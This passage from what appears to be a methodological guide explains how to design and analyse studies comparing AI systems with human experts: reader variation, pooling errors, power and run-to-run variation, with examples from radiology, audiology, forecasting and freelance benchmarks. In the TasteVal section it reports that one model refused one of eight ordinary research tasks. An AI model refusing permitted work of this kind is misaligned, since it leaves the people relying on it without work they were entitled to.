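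The formula gives 68 degrees of freedom with only four readers because most of the variance here comes from Cov2, which it treats as known exactly. That assumption is reasonable with a few hundred cases but doubtful with 20.

More readers would help only a little, because even with an unlimited number, the standard error could not fall below √0.001, or 0.032, and a lead of 0.06 would still have a P value of about 0.06. Only more cases would reduce Cov2.

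To estimate Cov2, investigators leave out each case in turn and recalculate every D_j. They then take the covariance between different readers' recalculated values and multiply it by roughly the number of cases. If the score is the share of correct answers, they can calculate the estimate directly from the answers.

Cov2, the covariance between two readers' differences from the AI, tends to be large because the AI's AUC is part of every difference. It equals the covariance between two readers' AUCs, plus the variance of the AI's AUC, minus twice the covariance between a reader's AUC and the AI's. Testing the readers' average AUC against 0.90, as if that were the AI's exact AUC, ignores the chance variation in the AI's result.

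Chakraborty doesn't add a term for variation between an AI's repeated runs on the same cases, because older detection programs varied much less than radiologists did. Language models can vary more. If the model judges each case in a separate conversation, the method above covers this variation, because a chance difference in one answer affects only that case. The method doesn't cover choices that affect every case, such as the wording of the prompt, so the result applies only to the configuration tested.

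### What case variation did to a real result

In 2013, Hupse and colleagues compared nine radiologists with an early detection program on mammograms from 120 healthy patients and 80 with a malignant mass. They used a t-test that treated the cases as fixed. Chakraborty analyzed a similar dataset from the same group, both with and without allowing for variation between cases. In two of the rows below, a judge had to mark the tumor's location to get credit.

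| Score | Radiologists | Program | P value, cases fixed | P value, cases random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.849 | 0.817 | 0.012 | 0.32 |
| Tumors located, at 20% false alarms | 71% | 59% | 0.00015 | 0.04 |
| Tumors located, at 5% false alarms | 49% | 45% | 0.22 | 0.67 |

When the test allows for variation between cases, the confidence interval for the radiologists' lead in AUC widens from 0.009–0.055 to −0.031–0.094, so the lead is no longer significant. Their larger lead in locating tumors at a 20% false-alarm rate remains significant, but only just. The P value also depends heavily on the score, which is a good reason for investigators to choose the score before they see the data.

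In 2016, Kooi and colleagues, from the same research group, tried a shortcut for comparing four radiologists with an AI. They used software built to compare two kinds of scan, entering the radiologists' ratings as one "test" and four identical copies of the AI's ratings as the other. The experts they consulted thought this was probably valid but weren't sure. It looks like the pooling error, because it treats one AI as four.

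Chakraborty found that the shortcut gives the same F, degrees of freedom and P value as the method with differences, because MS_T, MS_TR and Cov2 − Cov3 are each half the matching quantity for the differences, and the factor of one half cancels. The copies don't distort these results because the calculation accounts for the perfect correlation between them. However, the software's other output is wrong. For example, it estimates that radiologists don't differ in skill at all, which makes that output unsuitable for planning the size of a new study.

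### Crossed and split-plot designs

A fully crossed study, in which every reader judges every case, takes a lot of the readers' time because all of them must judge each added case. In a split-plot design, investigators divide the readers and cases into groups, and each group of readers judges only its own cases. The AI can still judge all the cases, and investigators compare it with each reader on the cases that reader saw.

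Suppose 12 readers each judge 240 cases. Suppose also that the variance of one reader's difference from the AI due to the cases is 0.0015, Cov2 is 0.001, and the variance of the readers' true differences from the AI is 0.0006. The variance due to the cases and Cov2 are both inversely proportional to the number of cases each reader judges.

| Design | Cases per reader | Total readings | Standard error of the average difference |
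|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 readers judge the same 240 cases | 240 | 2,880 | 0.033 |
| Three groups of four readers, each group with its own 80 cases | 80 | 960 | 0.034 |
| All 12 readers judge the same 80 cases | 80 | 960 | 0.056 |

The split-plot study uses a third as many readings as the largest study but is almost as precise here, because the largest study's 12 readings of each case give much of the same information. It is much more precise than the crossed study with the same number of readings, because it covers three times as many patients.

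However, investigators have to find the right answer for 240 cases instead of 80, which is expensive if each answer takes a biopsy or an expert panel. Readers in different groups are also harder to compare, since one group may have had easier cases. The analysis has to account for who was in which group, because readers in different groups share no cases and their errors are unrelated. *Multi-reader ROC Studies with Split-plot Designs* compares three methods for this, including extensions of OR and the U-statistic method.

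Sometimes the readers have to differ between conditions. Investigators might give reference books to only one of two groups of doctors, so that nobody judges a case twice. Differences in skill between the groups then add noise that would largely cancel out if the same doctors worked under both conditions. In an example from Hillis and Schartz with about 135 cases, a study needed eight readers if each used both tests, but 20 for the same power if each test had separate readers.

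### Reading order and washout periods

A simple comparison between AI and experts needs each expert to read each case only once. If all the experts read the cases in the same order, they would tire and do badly on the same final cases, which would then appear harder for people than they are. Giving each expert a different random order, as recommended earlier, avoids this.

Order matters more when experts judge the same cases twice, for example with and without the patient's history. They may do better the second time because they remember a case or have had practice. Suppose the history really adds three percentage points of accuracy and a second reading adds two, with or without the history. If all the experts read without the history first, it appears to add five points. If half of them start with the history, it appears to add one point for them and five for the others, which averages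 to the correct three.

This works only if the benefit of a second reading is the same in both orders. A reader who sees the history first may remember it when later reading the case without it, which cannot happen in the other order. Investigators therefore leave a washout period, typically four weeks, between the two readings so that readers forget the cases.

A gap of four weeks is probably long enough for an expert to forget one of 200 ordinary mammograms, but not a patient with a bizarre illness and a surprising diagnosis. For written cases of that kind, it is safer if nobody judges the same case twice. Each expert can judge half the cases in one condition and half in the other, with the halves swapped for the next expert. Most of the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment on clinical history worked in a similar way. This design makes the comparison less precise, because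 it can't compare the same expert's judgments of the same case in both conditions.

### The pooling error in the AI audiologist study

Older studies sometimes pooled data from several readers because ROCFIT, a widely used program, could analyze only one reader, according to *Evaluation of VGC Analyzer by Comparison with Gold Standard ROC Software*. Software for several readers has been free for years, but some new studies still pool their data.

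Li, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*, tested a GPT-5-based system that advises people with hearing problems. The system interviewed simulated patients by text in Chinese or English. Seventeen practicing audiologists interviewed the same patients, with one audiologist per case. Four audiologists rated the transcripts on 21 items without knowing which came from the AI, with two raters per transcript. Some raters had also conducted interviews, but none scored their own.

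In their primary analysis of 58 cases, Li and colleagues averaged the two raters' scores for each transcript and ran a paired t-test on the difference between the AI's and the audiologist's scores in each case. The AI averaged 4.30 out of 5 and the audiologists 2.96, a difference of 1.35 before rounding (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.54). The AI scored higher in all 58 cases.

Averaging the ratings for each case before testing avoids the pooling error for ratings, because each case counts once. The test still treats the 58 cases as independent, although each audiologist handled three or four of them. If half the variance in the gaps came from differences between audiologists, the standard error would rise from 0.10 to about 0.14, and the interval would run from about 1.05 to 1.65. The AI's lead would still be very large.

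Li and colleagues make the pooling error in one of their supporting analyses. They took the 115 instances in which one rater had scored both the AI and the audiologist on the same case. Three were ties, and the AI scored higher in 107 of the other 112. A sign test, which calculates how often a fair coin would do as well, gave P < 10⁻²⁰. As they point out, the test makes no assumption about the distribution of the scores. But it does assume that the 112 results are independent, even though they come from four raters, 17 audiologists and 58 cases, with most cases counted twice.

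The same test gives very different P values if each case, audiologist or rater counts only once. The row for audiologists assumes that all 17 appear in the 58 cases.

| What counts as one observation | AI ahead | One-sided P value |
|---|---|---|
| One rater's scores for one case | 107 of 112 | Below 10⁻²⁰ |
| A case | 58 of 58 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| An audiologist | 17 of 17 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| A rater | 4 of 4 | 0.06 |

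With only four raters, a sign test can't produce a P value below 0.06, however large the gap. The sizes of the raters' gaps, which were 0.64, 1.19, 1.38 and 2.34, are more informative. A t-test on them gives a P value of 0.03 and a confidence interval of about 0.3 to 2.5 for the average gap. Other raters would therefore probably also prefer the AI, but four raters are too few to estimate by how much. There is little doubt that the AI outscored these audiologists, but the tiny P value from the pooled test greatly exaggerates the evidence that other raters would agree.

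Another weakness of the study, which no test can fix, is that the researchers developed the AI's instructions using the same 21 items that the raters scored, while the audiologists never saw the items. Part of the AI's lead may therefore come from instructions tailored to those items.

Variation between raters also affects a secondary result, the difference between languages. The AI's lead was 1.75 in Chinese and 0.91 in English, and a test that treated the cases as independent gave P = 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the difference. But the rater with the gap of 2.34 had scored only Chinese transcripts. When Li and colleagues left out that rater, the lead in Chinese fell to about 1.3, and the difference between the languages roughly halved. They acknowledge that the study can't separate the effect of language from the effects of the raters and audiologists who worked in each language.

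## Deciding how many experts and cases are needed

The AI audiologist's lead was so large that four raters were enough to show it. Most AI systems lead experts by much less, and a small study would probably miss these smaller leads. A study's power is its chance of finding a significant difference when a true difference of a given size exists. Investigators usually aim for a power of at least 80%.

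Researchers first decide how large a difference between the AI and the radiologists would matter, and estimate how much results vary across radiologists and cases. They then choose a design, calculate its power and check the result by simulation. If they need more radiologists than they can recruit, they change the design or the target difference.

### The smallest difference that matters

Hillis and Schartz recommend planning for the smallest difference that would matter clinically. AUC is abstract, so it helps to convert differences in it into numbers of patients. In the bell-curve model used earlier, raising the AUC from 0.80 to 0.85 raises sensitivity from 46% to 57% at a false-alarm rate of 10%. Among 10,000 women screened, that means finding about eight more of the 70 cancers.

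Some researchers plan instead around the difference a pilot study found. In the MRI study of torn aortas, that difference was 0.044, but the true difference could have been much smaller. If it were 0.02, a study sized to detect 0.044 would be far too small. Hillis and Schartz would generally accept this approach only when nobody can say what size of difference would matter to patients.

### Estimating the variation

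When a stand-alone AI is compared with the average reader, statistical power depends on how much the readers' true AUCs differ, how much chance variation in the cases affects every reader's difference from the AI, and how much other noise each reader's result contains. Adding cases reduces the last two but not the first. In one example from *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters* (2022), doubling the number of cases halved the error variance and left the variance between readers unchanged.

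The best estimates come from a pilot or a similar published study, although Hillis and Schartz complain that researchers rarely publish such estimates. Pilots are often too small to measure variation between readers well. If readers' true AUCs have a standard deviation of 0.04, a pilot with five readers could easily give an estimate from 0.014 to 0.067, even with unlimited cases. Investigators should therefore calculate power for several plausible values of the standard deviation.

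Investigators without a pilot study can estimate the standard deviation of experts' true accuracy by guessing its range. The middle 95% of a bell curve spans 3.92 standard deviations, so investigators who expect about 95% of radiologists to have true AUCs between 0.77 and 0.93 are assuming a standard deviation of about 0.04.

The number of diseased cases matters as much as the total number of cases. A formula that Hillis and Schartz recommend for rough planning gives one reader with an AUC of 0.85 a standard error of 0.031 on 100 diseased and 100 healthy cases, and 0.058 on 20 diseased and 180 healthy cases. Their software assumes that the new study will have the same proportion of diseased cases as the pilot.

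### Power for an AI against the average reader

Suppose the readers' true AUCs have a standard deviation of 0.04 (a variance of 0.0016). With 100 cases, the covariance due to shared cases is 0.0009 and the residual variance is 0.0006, and both fall in proportion to the number of cases. With J readers and c cases, the variance of the average difference from the AI is

0.0016/J + (0.0009 + 0.0006/J) × 100/c

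The table gives the power to detect a true difference of 0.05 with a two-sided test at the 5% level.

| Readers | Cases | Total readings | Standard error | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 0.037 | 26% |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.032 | 35% |
| 5 | 400 | 2,000 | 0.024 | 48% |
| 20 | 400 | 8,000 | 0.018 | 80% |

Quadrupling the readers on 100 cases barely helps, because all of them judge the same 100 cases. Even with unlimited readers, the standard error would be 0.03 and the power 38%. Five readers with unlimited cases would reach only about 56% power, because those five might be unusually good or bad.

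Other combinations also give 80% power. Ten readers would need about 700 cases, and 40 readers would need about 330. With fewer than about 280 cases, no number of readers would be enough to reach 80%.

A split-plot design, in which groups of readers judge different cases, needs far fewer readings than a design in which every reader judges every case. If 20 readers and 400 cases were split into four groups, each with five readers and 100 cases, the study would have 2,000 readings instead of 8,000, and its power would still be about 77%.

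These figures depend on the guessed standard deviation among readers. If the true value were 0.06, the power with 20 readers and 400 cases would be 68%.

### Checking the plan by simulation

Power formulas rely on approximations that can fail when there are few diseased cases or when readers are nearly perfect. Investigators can instead estimate power by simulation. For each simulated study, a program draws each reader's skill and each case's difficulty at random from the assumed distributions, generates ratings for the readers and the AI, and runs the exact analysis planned for the real study. The share of simulated studies with a significant result estimates the power. With 2,000 simulated studies, this estimate is accurate to about two percentage points.

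Investigators should also simulate studies in which the AI and the average reader are equally good. About 5% of these should give a significant result. If 12% do, the analysis is flawed, and its high power is partly due to false positives. Simulations can also include practical problems, such as two readers dropping out halfway.

### Power for a non-inferiority claim

For a non-inferiority claim, Hillis and Schartz add the margin to the AI's expected lead and calculate the power as if that sum were the difference to detect. They use a one-sided test at the 2.5% level, which matches a two-sided test at 5%. With a margin of 0.05, the worked example gives:

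| Readers and cases | AI truly 0.02 worse | AI truly equal | AI truly 0.02 better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 100 | 12% | 26% | 46% |
| 20 and 100 | 15% | 35% | 60% |
| 5 and 400 | 21% | 48% | 76% |
| 20 and 400 | 39% | 80% | 98% |

With a non-inferiority margin of 0.05, showing that an AI exactly as good as the average reader is non-inferior takes as large a study as showing that an AI with a lead of 0.05 is superior. Investigators who overestimate the AI can make the study too small. If they expect a lead of 0.02, five readers and 400 cases look almost sufficient, but if the AI is only equal to the average reader, the study will fail to show non-inferiority more often than not. Halving the margin to 0.025 would take about four times as many readers and four times as many cases.

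In *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used a pilot to calculate how many readers and cases they needed to show that an AI model's accuracy was within 0.1 of human readers'. They had built the model to imitate people at telling a short line from a pair of dots in simulated brain scans. In the pilot, three trained readers who were not physicians judged 50 pairs of images, and the model's accuracy came from 4,000 pairs. The calculation called for four readers and 640 pairs, with each reader judging a separate 160.

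In all four conditions, the interval for the difference stayed within the margin, though it reached 0.095 in two of them. But the margin was generous: in one condition the model was right 95% of the time and the readers 89%, a significant difference that still counted as similar. Yu and colleagues justified the margin by how widely readers' AUCs vary in published studies. A margin set this way is easier for a model to meet when readers differ more, however harmful its errors would be.

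### Published tables and the AI-REACT plan

Investigators without pilot data can get a rough idea of the numbers from published tables. Obuchowski (2000) tabulated the readers and patients needed for ROC studies, calling her figures "initial ballpark estimates", and found that four readers are usually too few when readers vary a lot. Obuchowski and Hillis (2011), in *Sample size tables for computer-aided detection studies*, provide similar tables for studies of software that helps readers find abnormalities, where a patient may have several. They warn that their numbers may be larger than many such studies need, and advise investigators to do their own calculation with any pilot data they have.

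Hillis and Schartz's calculation from the MRI study shows a similar pattern. To detect an AUC difference of 0.05 between two kinds of scan with 80% power, five readers would need 213 cases, six would need 170 and seven would need 148. Three readers would not be enough even with 2,000 cases. If the conclusion had to hold only for the five readers in the study, 126 cases would be enough. *FOCUS* (2026), a study of an AI system that reads tissue slides during brain surgery, compared the AI with the mean of six readers using a test that allowed only for variation between cases, so its P values for that comparison apply only to those six readers.

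In *AI assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation (AI-REACT)*, Fu, Novak and colleagues (2024) planned a British study of software that looks for bleeding and other emergencies on CT scans of the head. They planned to recruit 15 emergency clinicians, ten general radiologists and five radiographers, who would each read every scan without the software and then, after a two-week break, with it. They calculated that 30 readers and at least 135 scans, 82 of them with a critical finding, would give 80% power to detect an AUC difference of 0.05. They assumed an average AUC of 0.75, a gap of 0.30 between the best and worst readers, a gap of 0.05 between two readings by the same person, and a correlation of 0.35. Because the calculation rested on these assumptions, they raised the number of scans to 150.

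### What changes when the AI stands alone

Most of these plans and tables are for comparing readers with and without AI, or with two kinds of scan. Each reader in those studies serves as their own control, so differences in skill between readers cancel out, and only differences in how much each reader gains add noise. When readers are compared against the AI itself, all the variation in their skill adds noise.

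In the MRI study, the readers' true differences between the two scans had an estimated standard deviation of 0.02, half the 0.04 that the worked example assumes for skill. If investigators mistakenly used 0.02 in that example, five readers and 400 cases would appear to give 76% power instead of the actual 48%.

A reader's errors may also be less similar to an AI's errors than to the reader's own errors on a second reading. Less of the variation between cases then cancels out, so the study needs more cases. AI-REACT illustrates both effects. Its best and worst readers, out of 30, differed by 0.30, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.07 between readers. With that and the case variances from the worked example, 30 readers and 150 scans would give only about 42% power to detect a stand-alone AI's lead of 0.05.

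The stand-alone design is simpler in other ways. Each reader judges each case once, so there is no washout period, and the analysis needs three variance estimates instead of six, according to *Standalone CAD vs. Radiologists*. Researchers can therefore add more cases in place of the second readings that a with-and-without study requires.

### Runs, prompts and versions

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, and *ReasonBENCH* (2025) points out that commercial providers seldom guarantee repeatable output. In *When Elo Lies* (2026), researchers ran models three times on the same eight programming contests. One model's average rating fell from 1832 on the first run to 1483 on the third, while another's stayed within 30 points.

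*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of one AI agent on the same 95 tasks. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Experts who scored 68% would have beaten the agent on some runs and lost on others. If luck affected each task separately, the standard deviation would be at most about 4.7 points, so something may have affected many tasks at once, possibly the AI judge, which wrote new scoring points for each run. Chance could also explain the excess, because the standard deviation has a standard error of about 0.8 points. This uses a formula from *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which divides the standard deviation by √(2(N − 1)) for N runs.

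Averaging several runs reduces this noise but not the uncertainty that comes from the choice of cases. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured both by giving 16 models 99 programming problems, five times each with two different prompts. On average, about 80% of the problems were solved on all five runs or on none, so repeated runs could add little information. Unlimited runs would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. For the median model, three runs narrow the interval about as much as adding 20% more problems would, and unlimited runs about as much as adding 34% more.

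The best number of AI runs per case depends on the cost of a run relative to a new case. Each new case requires a reference standard and a reading from every expert, while another AI run may cost a few cents. Zhou and colleagues' formula gives five or six runs as the best number if a case costs 100 times as much as a run, and using slightly more or fewer changes precision little. They recommend a pilot of two or three runs to measure the variation, then spending the remaining budget on problems. Their models wrote short programs at a low temperature, which makes answers less random. Agents that take dozens of steps may vary much more and need more runs.

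Investigators should score each run separately and average the scores. Taking the majority answer would test a different system, one that runs the model several times per case, and reporting the best run would repeat the best-of-many error described earlier. Investigators also should not count five runs on 99 problems as 495 independent results. In Zhou and colleagues' data, doing so made the interval for performance on new problems about half as wide as it should have been.

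If a claim is meant to cover a model however people prompt it, the study needs a sample of prompts as well as a sample of readers. More runs with the same prompt aren't enough. Suppose the choice of prompt changes the AI's AUC with a standard deviation of 0.02. In a study with one prompt, 20 readers and 400 cases, accounting for this variation lowers power from 80% to about 46%. Averaging over five prompts raises it to about 71%.

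A new version of a model is a new system, so investigators should record the exact version and the test dates. They can run a later version on the same cases and reuse the experts' answers if the cases are not in its training data.

### Signs of an underpowered study

Even a carefully planned study can yield too little evidence for a firm conclusion. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation (AI-REACT)*, Novak, Shah and colleagues (2026) report that AI software raised readers' sensitivity from 82.8% to 89.7% and lowered their specificity from 84.5% to 78.9%. They describe the AUC as "unchanged" (P = 0.076) and conclude that the software shifted the readers' threshold without improving their ability to tell the scans apart. If the study was as precise as planned, that P value corresponds to an increase in AUC of about 0.03, with a confidence interval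 from roughly zero to 0.07. The interval includes the 0.05 difference the study was designed to detect, so the readers' ability to tell the scans apart may well have improved.

Results for individual findings are much less certain. The plan required only ten scans with each finding. For mass effect, a sign that something is pressing on the brain, the software's stand-alone AUC was 0.604, with an interval from 0.435 (worse than guessing) to 0.774 (fairly good). Its sensitivity for mass effect was 28.6%, with a surprisingly narrow interval of 21.6% to 36.6%, about the width expected if all 150 scans had shown mass effect. Finding 4 of 14 cases would also give 28.6%, but with an interval from about 8% to 58%. Five radiographers are also too few to show how radiographers in general would perform.

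Results from small subgroups can look impressive in reviews, where the counts are easy to miss. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, reports a stand-alone sensitivity of 90% for lung cancer on chest X-rays and notes that this figure is based on ten cancers. Detecting nine out of ten cancers is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%.

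A missing power calculation is another warning sign. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study of 17 readers and 500 cases in Singapore, justified its size by calculating that the confidence interval for any one reader's AUC would be at most 0.227 wide. Planning for a narrow interval is a reasonable alternative to planning for power, but the interval should be for the difference the study is about, because the precision of one reader's score doesn't determine the precision of the average difference between two conditions. Calculating power afterward from the observed result adds no information beyond the confidence interval.

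A significant result from a small study can overstate the true difference. With five readers and 100 cases, as in the worked example, an AI's lead must reach about 0.074 to be significant. If the true lead is 0.05, every significant result in the AI's favor will overstate it by about half or more. The same problem affects subgroups within larger studies. *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) found that an AI's report raised clinicians' accuracy by 7.0 percentage points overall. Among 34 patients with cancer or precancerous growths, it raised the clinicians' sensitivity by 21.1 points, with an interval from 4.3 to 42.0. The gain is probably real, but a repeat study sized to detect an increase of 21 points could easily be too small.

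## Forecasting, research and paid work: comparisons outside medicine

Power calculations usually assume that each expert can judge dozens or hundreds of cases. Experts can do that with X-rays, but they can attempt only one or a few machine learning problems if each takes 67 hours. Both sides also need tools, such as computers and search engines, so investigators have to decide how much time, computing and money each side may use. Many of these tasks have no single right answer, so people have to judge the quality of the work.

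### Eight research problems and 24 experts

*TasteVal* tests how well an AI system plans machine learning experiments and interprets the results. It has eight open-ended tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model, and scores each solution on data that the participant can't see.

Participants don't write code, so that differences in coding skill don't affect the comparison. They describe an experiment in words, and a separate AI agent programs it, runs it and reports the results. All participants use the same agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and the researchers don't tell it whether it is working for a person or a model. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end Nvidia chip, within 120 hours overall.

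The researchers recruited 24 people with relevant research experience, who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each person to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before starting. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

The main score is the ratio of the computing each side needs to reach the same result. If the best expert uses 40 hours of computing and the AI uses 20, the AI is twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

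The interval is wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and the ratio varies a lot between them. Halving its width on a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios, would take about four times as many tasks. An expert attempt cost $9,123 on average, so the 24 attempts cost about $219,000, and 32 tasks at the same number of attempts per task would cost about $876,000.

The best of several people's attempts is harder to beat than an average recruit's attempt. If three equally skilled people attempt a task, the best score is expected to be about 0.85 standard deviations above their average, while the model's score is an average of six runs per task.

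But the best of two or three recruits may be far from the best researcher in the field. Each person attempted only one task, so the study can't separate an expert's skill from the task's difficulty. The confidence interval accounts for the choice of tasks and differences between the model's runs, but not for the choice of experts. The result supports the claim that Opus 5.5 used computing more efficiently than the best of these recruits on tasks like these, but it is weaker evidence about machine learning researchers in general.

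The figure of 2.3 is also indirect. Once a model passes the experts' best score, a direct comparison can't show how much further it went, so the researchers compared Opus 5.5 with an older model, Opus 5.0, and used other models to convert the result into a ratio to the experts. The final scores can be compared directly. On a scale where a naive solution scores 0 and the best expert attempt scores 1, Opus 5.5 averaged 1.14, with an interval from 1.01 to 1.31. This lead is much smaller, and the interval only just excludes a tie.

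Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, and the researchers treated the refusal as missing data. Leaving out that task for everyone barely changes the result, but a laboratory that needed all eight tasks done would count the refusal as a failure.

### Matching time, computing and money

*TasteVal* gave the AI and the human experts the same computing budget for experiments, but an average run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert attempt. Neither the model's thinking nor the experts' counted against the computing budget. An equal computing budget suits a claim about who makes better use of scarce chips. For a claim about who gets more done for the same money, the AI should have had about 30 times as much to spend.

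More spending might have helped. In one experiment, the researchers did not let Opus 5.0 wait idly for results until it had written a large amount of text, most of it reasoning. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38 and its cost rose by 53%, but the interval for the efficiency gain, 0.86 to 2.18, includes the possibility of no gain.

Other conditions may have held the experts back. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, although many researchers now do so at work. They also had to learn an unfamiliar way of working, in which a monitor rejected descriptions that were too vague for the coding agent to follow. The best expert attempts had 5.6 rejections per task, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5. Across all the experts, the rejection rate fell by 69% between the first and last ten hours of computing. Rejections used no computing, but a practice task would have let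 the experts learn the system before the test.

The tasks also gave both sides a clear measure of progress, which real research often lacks. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. The experts never worked with the scoring method hidden, so their efficiency might have dropped too.

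Time limits can decide the winner even on tasks that take seconds. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed this with multiple-choice questions about pictures. The study recruited 153 people, most of them online and none chosen for expertise, and drew 960 questions from ten AI benchmarks. In some trials, participants saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and the question only afterward. In others, they read the question first and then looked at the picture for as long as they liked.

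People were right 66.9% of the time after a glimpse and 81.0% of the time when they knew the question and had unlimited time. On one benchmark, the gap reached 24 percentage points. Of the 20 AI models tested on the same questions, 13 beat the people who had only a glimpse, but only six beat the people with unlimited time, even though the models' answers were the same in both comparisons.

Few benchmark reports include enough detail to spot this problem. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of this type. Of these, 49 included a human baseline, and 28 of those did not give the number of participants. Only one report stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. The experiments may have been sound, but the documentation is too poor for readers to tell.

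A test can still be unfair when people have unlimited time. On a benchmark that involves finding small details in large pictures, the published human score was 98.95%, but participants in the new study reached at most 60.6%. They saw each picture at a fixed size, so some details may have been too small to see. Kang and colleagues recommend showing people the question first, letting them work at their own pace, and either letting them zoom in or stating that the screen limited their score. For tasks that take hours, investigators should also report the time each expert spent, the tools they had and the total cost.

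### Professional forecasters against bots

Forecasting suits comparisons between AI systems and human experts better than most open-ended work does, because events eventually settle the right answer. In FutureEval, a series of tournaments run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, professional forecasters and AI bots predict the same events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question.

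For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome to the probability the professionals gave it. If the professionals gave 70% to an event that happened, a gap of 0.26 points means the bots gave it 69.8%. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points, which would put the bots at 57%.

The summer gap of 0.26 points was not statistically significant (P = 0.935). These figures imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6.5 points worse for the bots to about 6 points better. At the worse end, the bots would have given that event a 66% chance instead of 70%. Metaculus set no equivalence margin, so readers have to decide whether a gap of that size matters.

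In Metaculus's spring tournament, the organizers chose the bot team using questions that the professionals did not answer, so that picking the best of many bots would not inflate the team's score in the comparison. They then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

Combining forecasts seems to have helped the bots more. In the summer, the teams were almost level, but professionals took the top four places in the individual ranking and six of the top ten. This may be because the professionals could see and discuss one another's forecasts, at least in the spring, so each person's forecast already drew on the group's knowledge. The summer near-tie applies only to a team of the best bots. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

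#### Question choice

The professionals' 99 questions in the spring were a nearly random sample of the bots' questions, so neither side could choose topics that suited it. But the result depends on the mix of question types. The bots led by 3.5 points on questions with a numerical answer and trailed by 2.5 on yes-or-no questions and 5.0 on multiple-choice ones. With only nine multiple-choice questions, these differences are uncertain, but a tournament with more numerical questions might have put the bots ahead.

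The questions also concerned events a few months away at most. *Not So Fast*, a post by Good Judgment, points out that this limits what anyone can conclude. The company sells forecasts by people with outstanding records, so it has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but the objection is sound. Short-term questions may reward quick searching for recent news more than judgment about slow changes.

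The way forecasters enter their answers can affect their scores. Some bots did better on numerical questions by putting all the probability on whole numbers, which software can do easily but a person clicking on a screen can't. Metaculus converted such questions to a format that removed this advantage.

#### Forecast timing

In the spring, the professionals had three days for each question, while the bots forecast only in the last 90 minutes. The organizers scored the forecasts that stood when the question closed. The professionals had more time to think, but the bots could use the latest news. A professional who finished on the first day would miss company results announced on the third unless they updated their forecast.

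Investigators could ask the professionals to confirm or revise their forecasts in the same final 90 minutes. They could also record when each professional last updated a forecast and check whether the bots did better against older forecasts. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, so the bots could not copy them.

Timing is a bigger problem when the two sides answer questions from different years. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI models with superforecasters, people who were exceptionally accurate in past contests. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. If those questions were harder or easier than the estimate allows for, the comparison would be wrong. The uncertainty ranges of the two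 sides also overlap. Good Judgment disputes the claim of parity and argues that another one-off round with superforecasters would only lead to the same problem again. Live contests like FutureEval avoid this problem, but organizers have to pay the experts every season.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can complete real freelance jobs in fields such as 3D modeling, architecture, video animation and data analysis. According to The Decoder, it includes 240 projects, worth $600 each on average, from 358 verified freelancers. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they rate the AI's work at least as good.

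When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave a rate of 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

The July tests used a new setup as well as stronger models. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, a second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for corrections. The agents could spend up to $150 per project with Fable 5 and $50 with the other models. The different limits make it harder to compare models, but both were far below what the average client had paid. The professionals had taken a median of 11.5 hours per project.

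Fable 5 had attempted 218 of the 240 projects when US export controls interrupted the first round of tests. It succeeded on 35 of them, or 16.1%. Its success rate across all 240 would have been 14.6% if it had failed the other 22, and about 24% if it had succeeded on all of them. Reporting both extremes is a simple way to show how much missing tasks could change a result.

The index has no score for people, because the professional's work is the standard. Nobody knows how often a second freelancer's work would be judged at least as good as the first one's. If the two were equally skilled, the second would pass on half the projects if evaluators never declared a tie, and on 65% if they declared a tie on 30% of projects. An automation rate of 41.3% could therefore be closer to human performance than it looks. But 新智元 describes the standard as work that a reasonable client would accept, and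 a competent second freelancer might meet that standard on nearly every project.

Investigators could settle this by hiring a second freelancer for each project in a random sample and having the evaluators grade the new work without knowing who produced it. At the average price, 60 projects would cost about $36,000.

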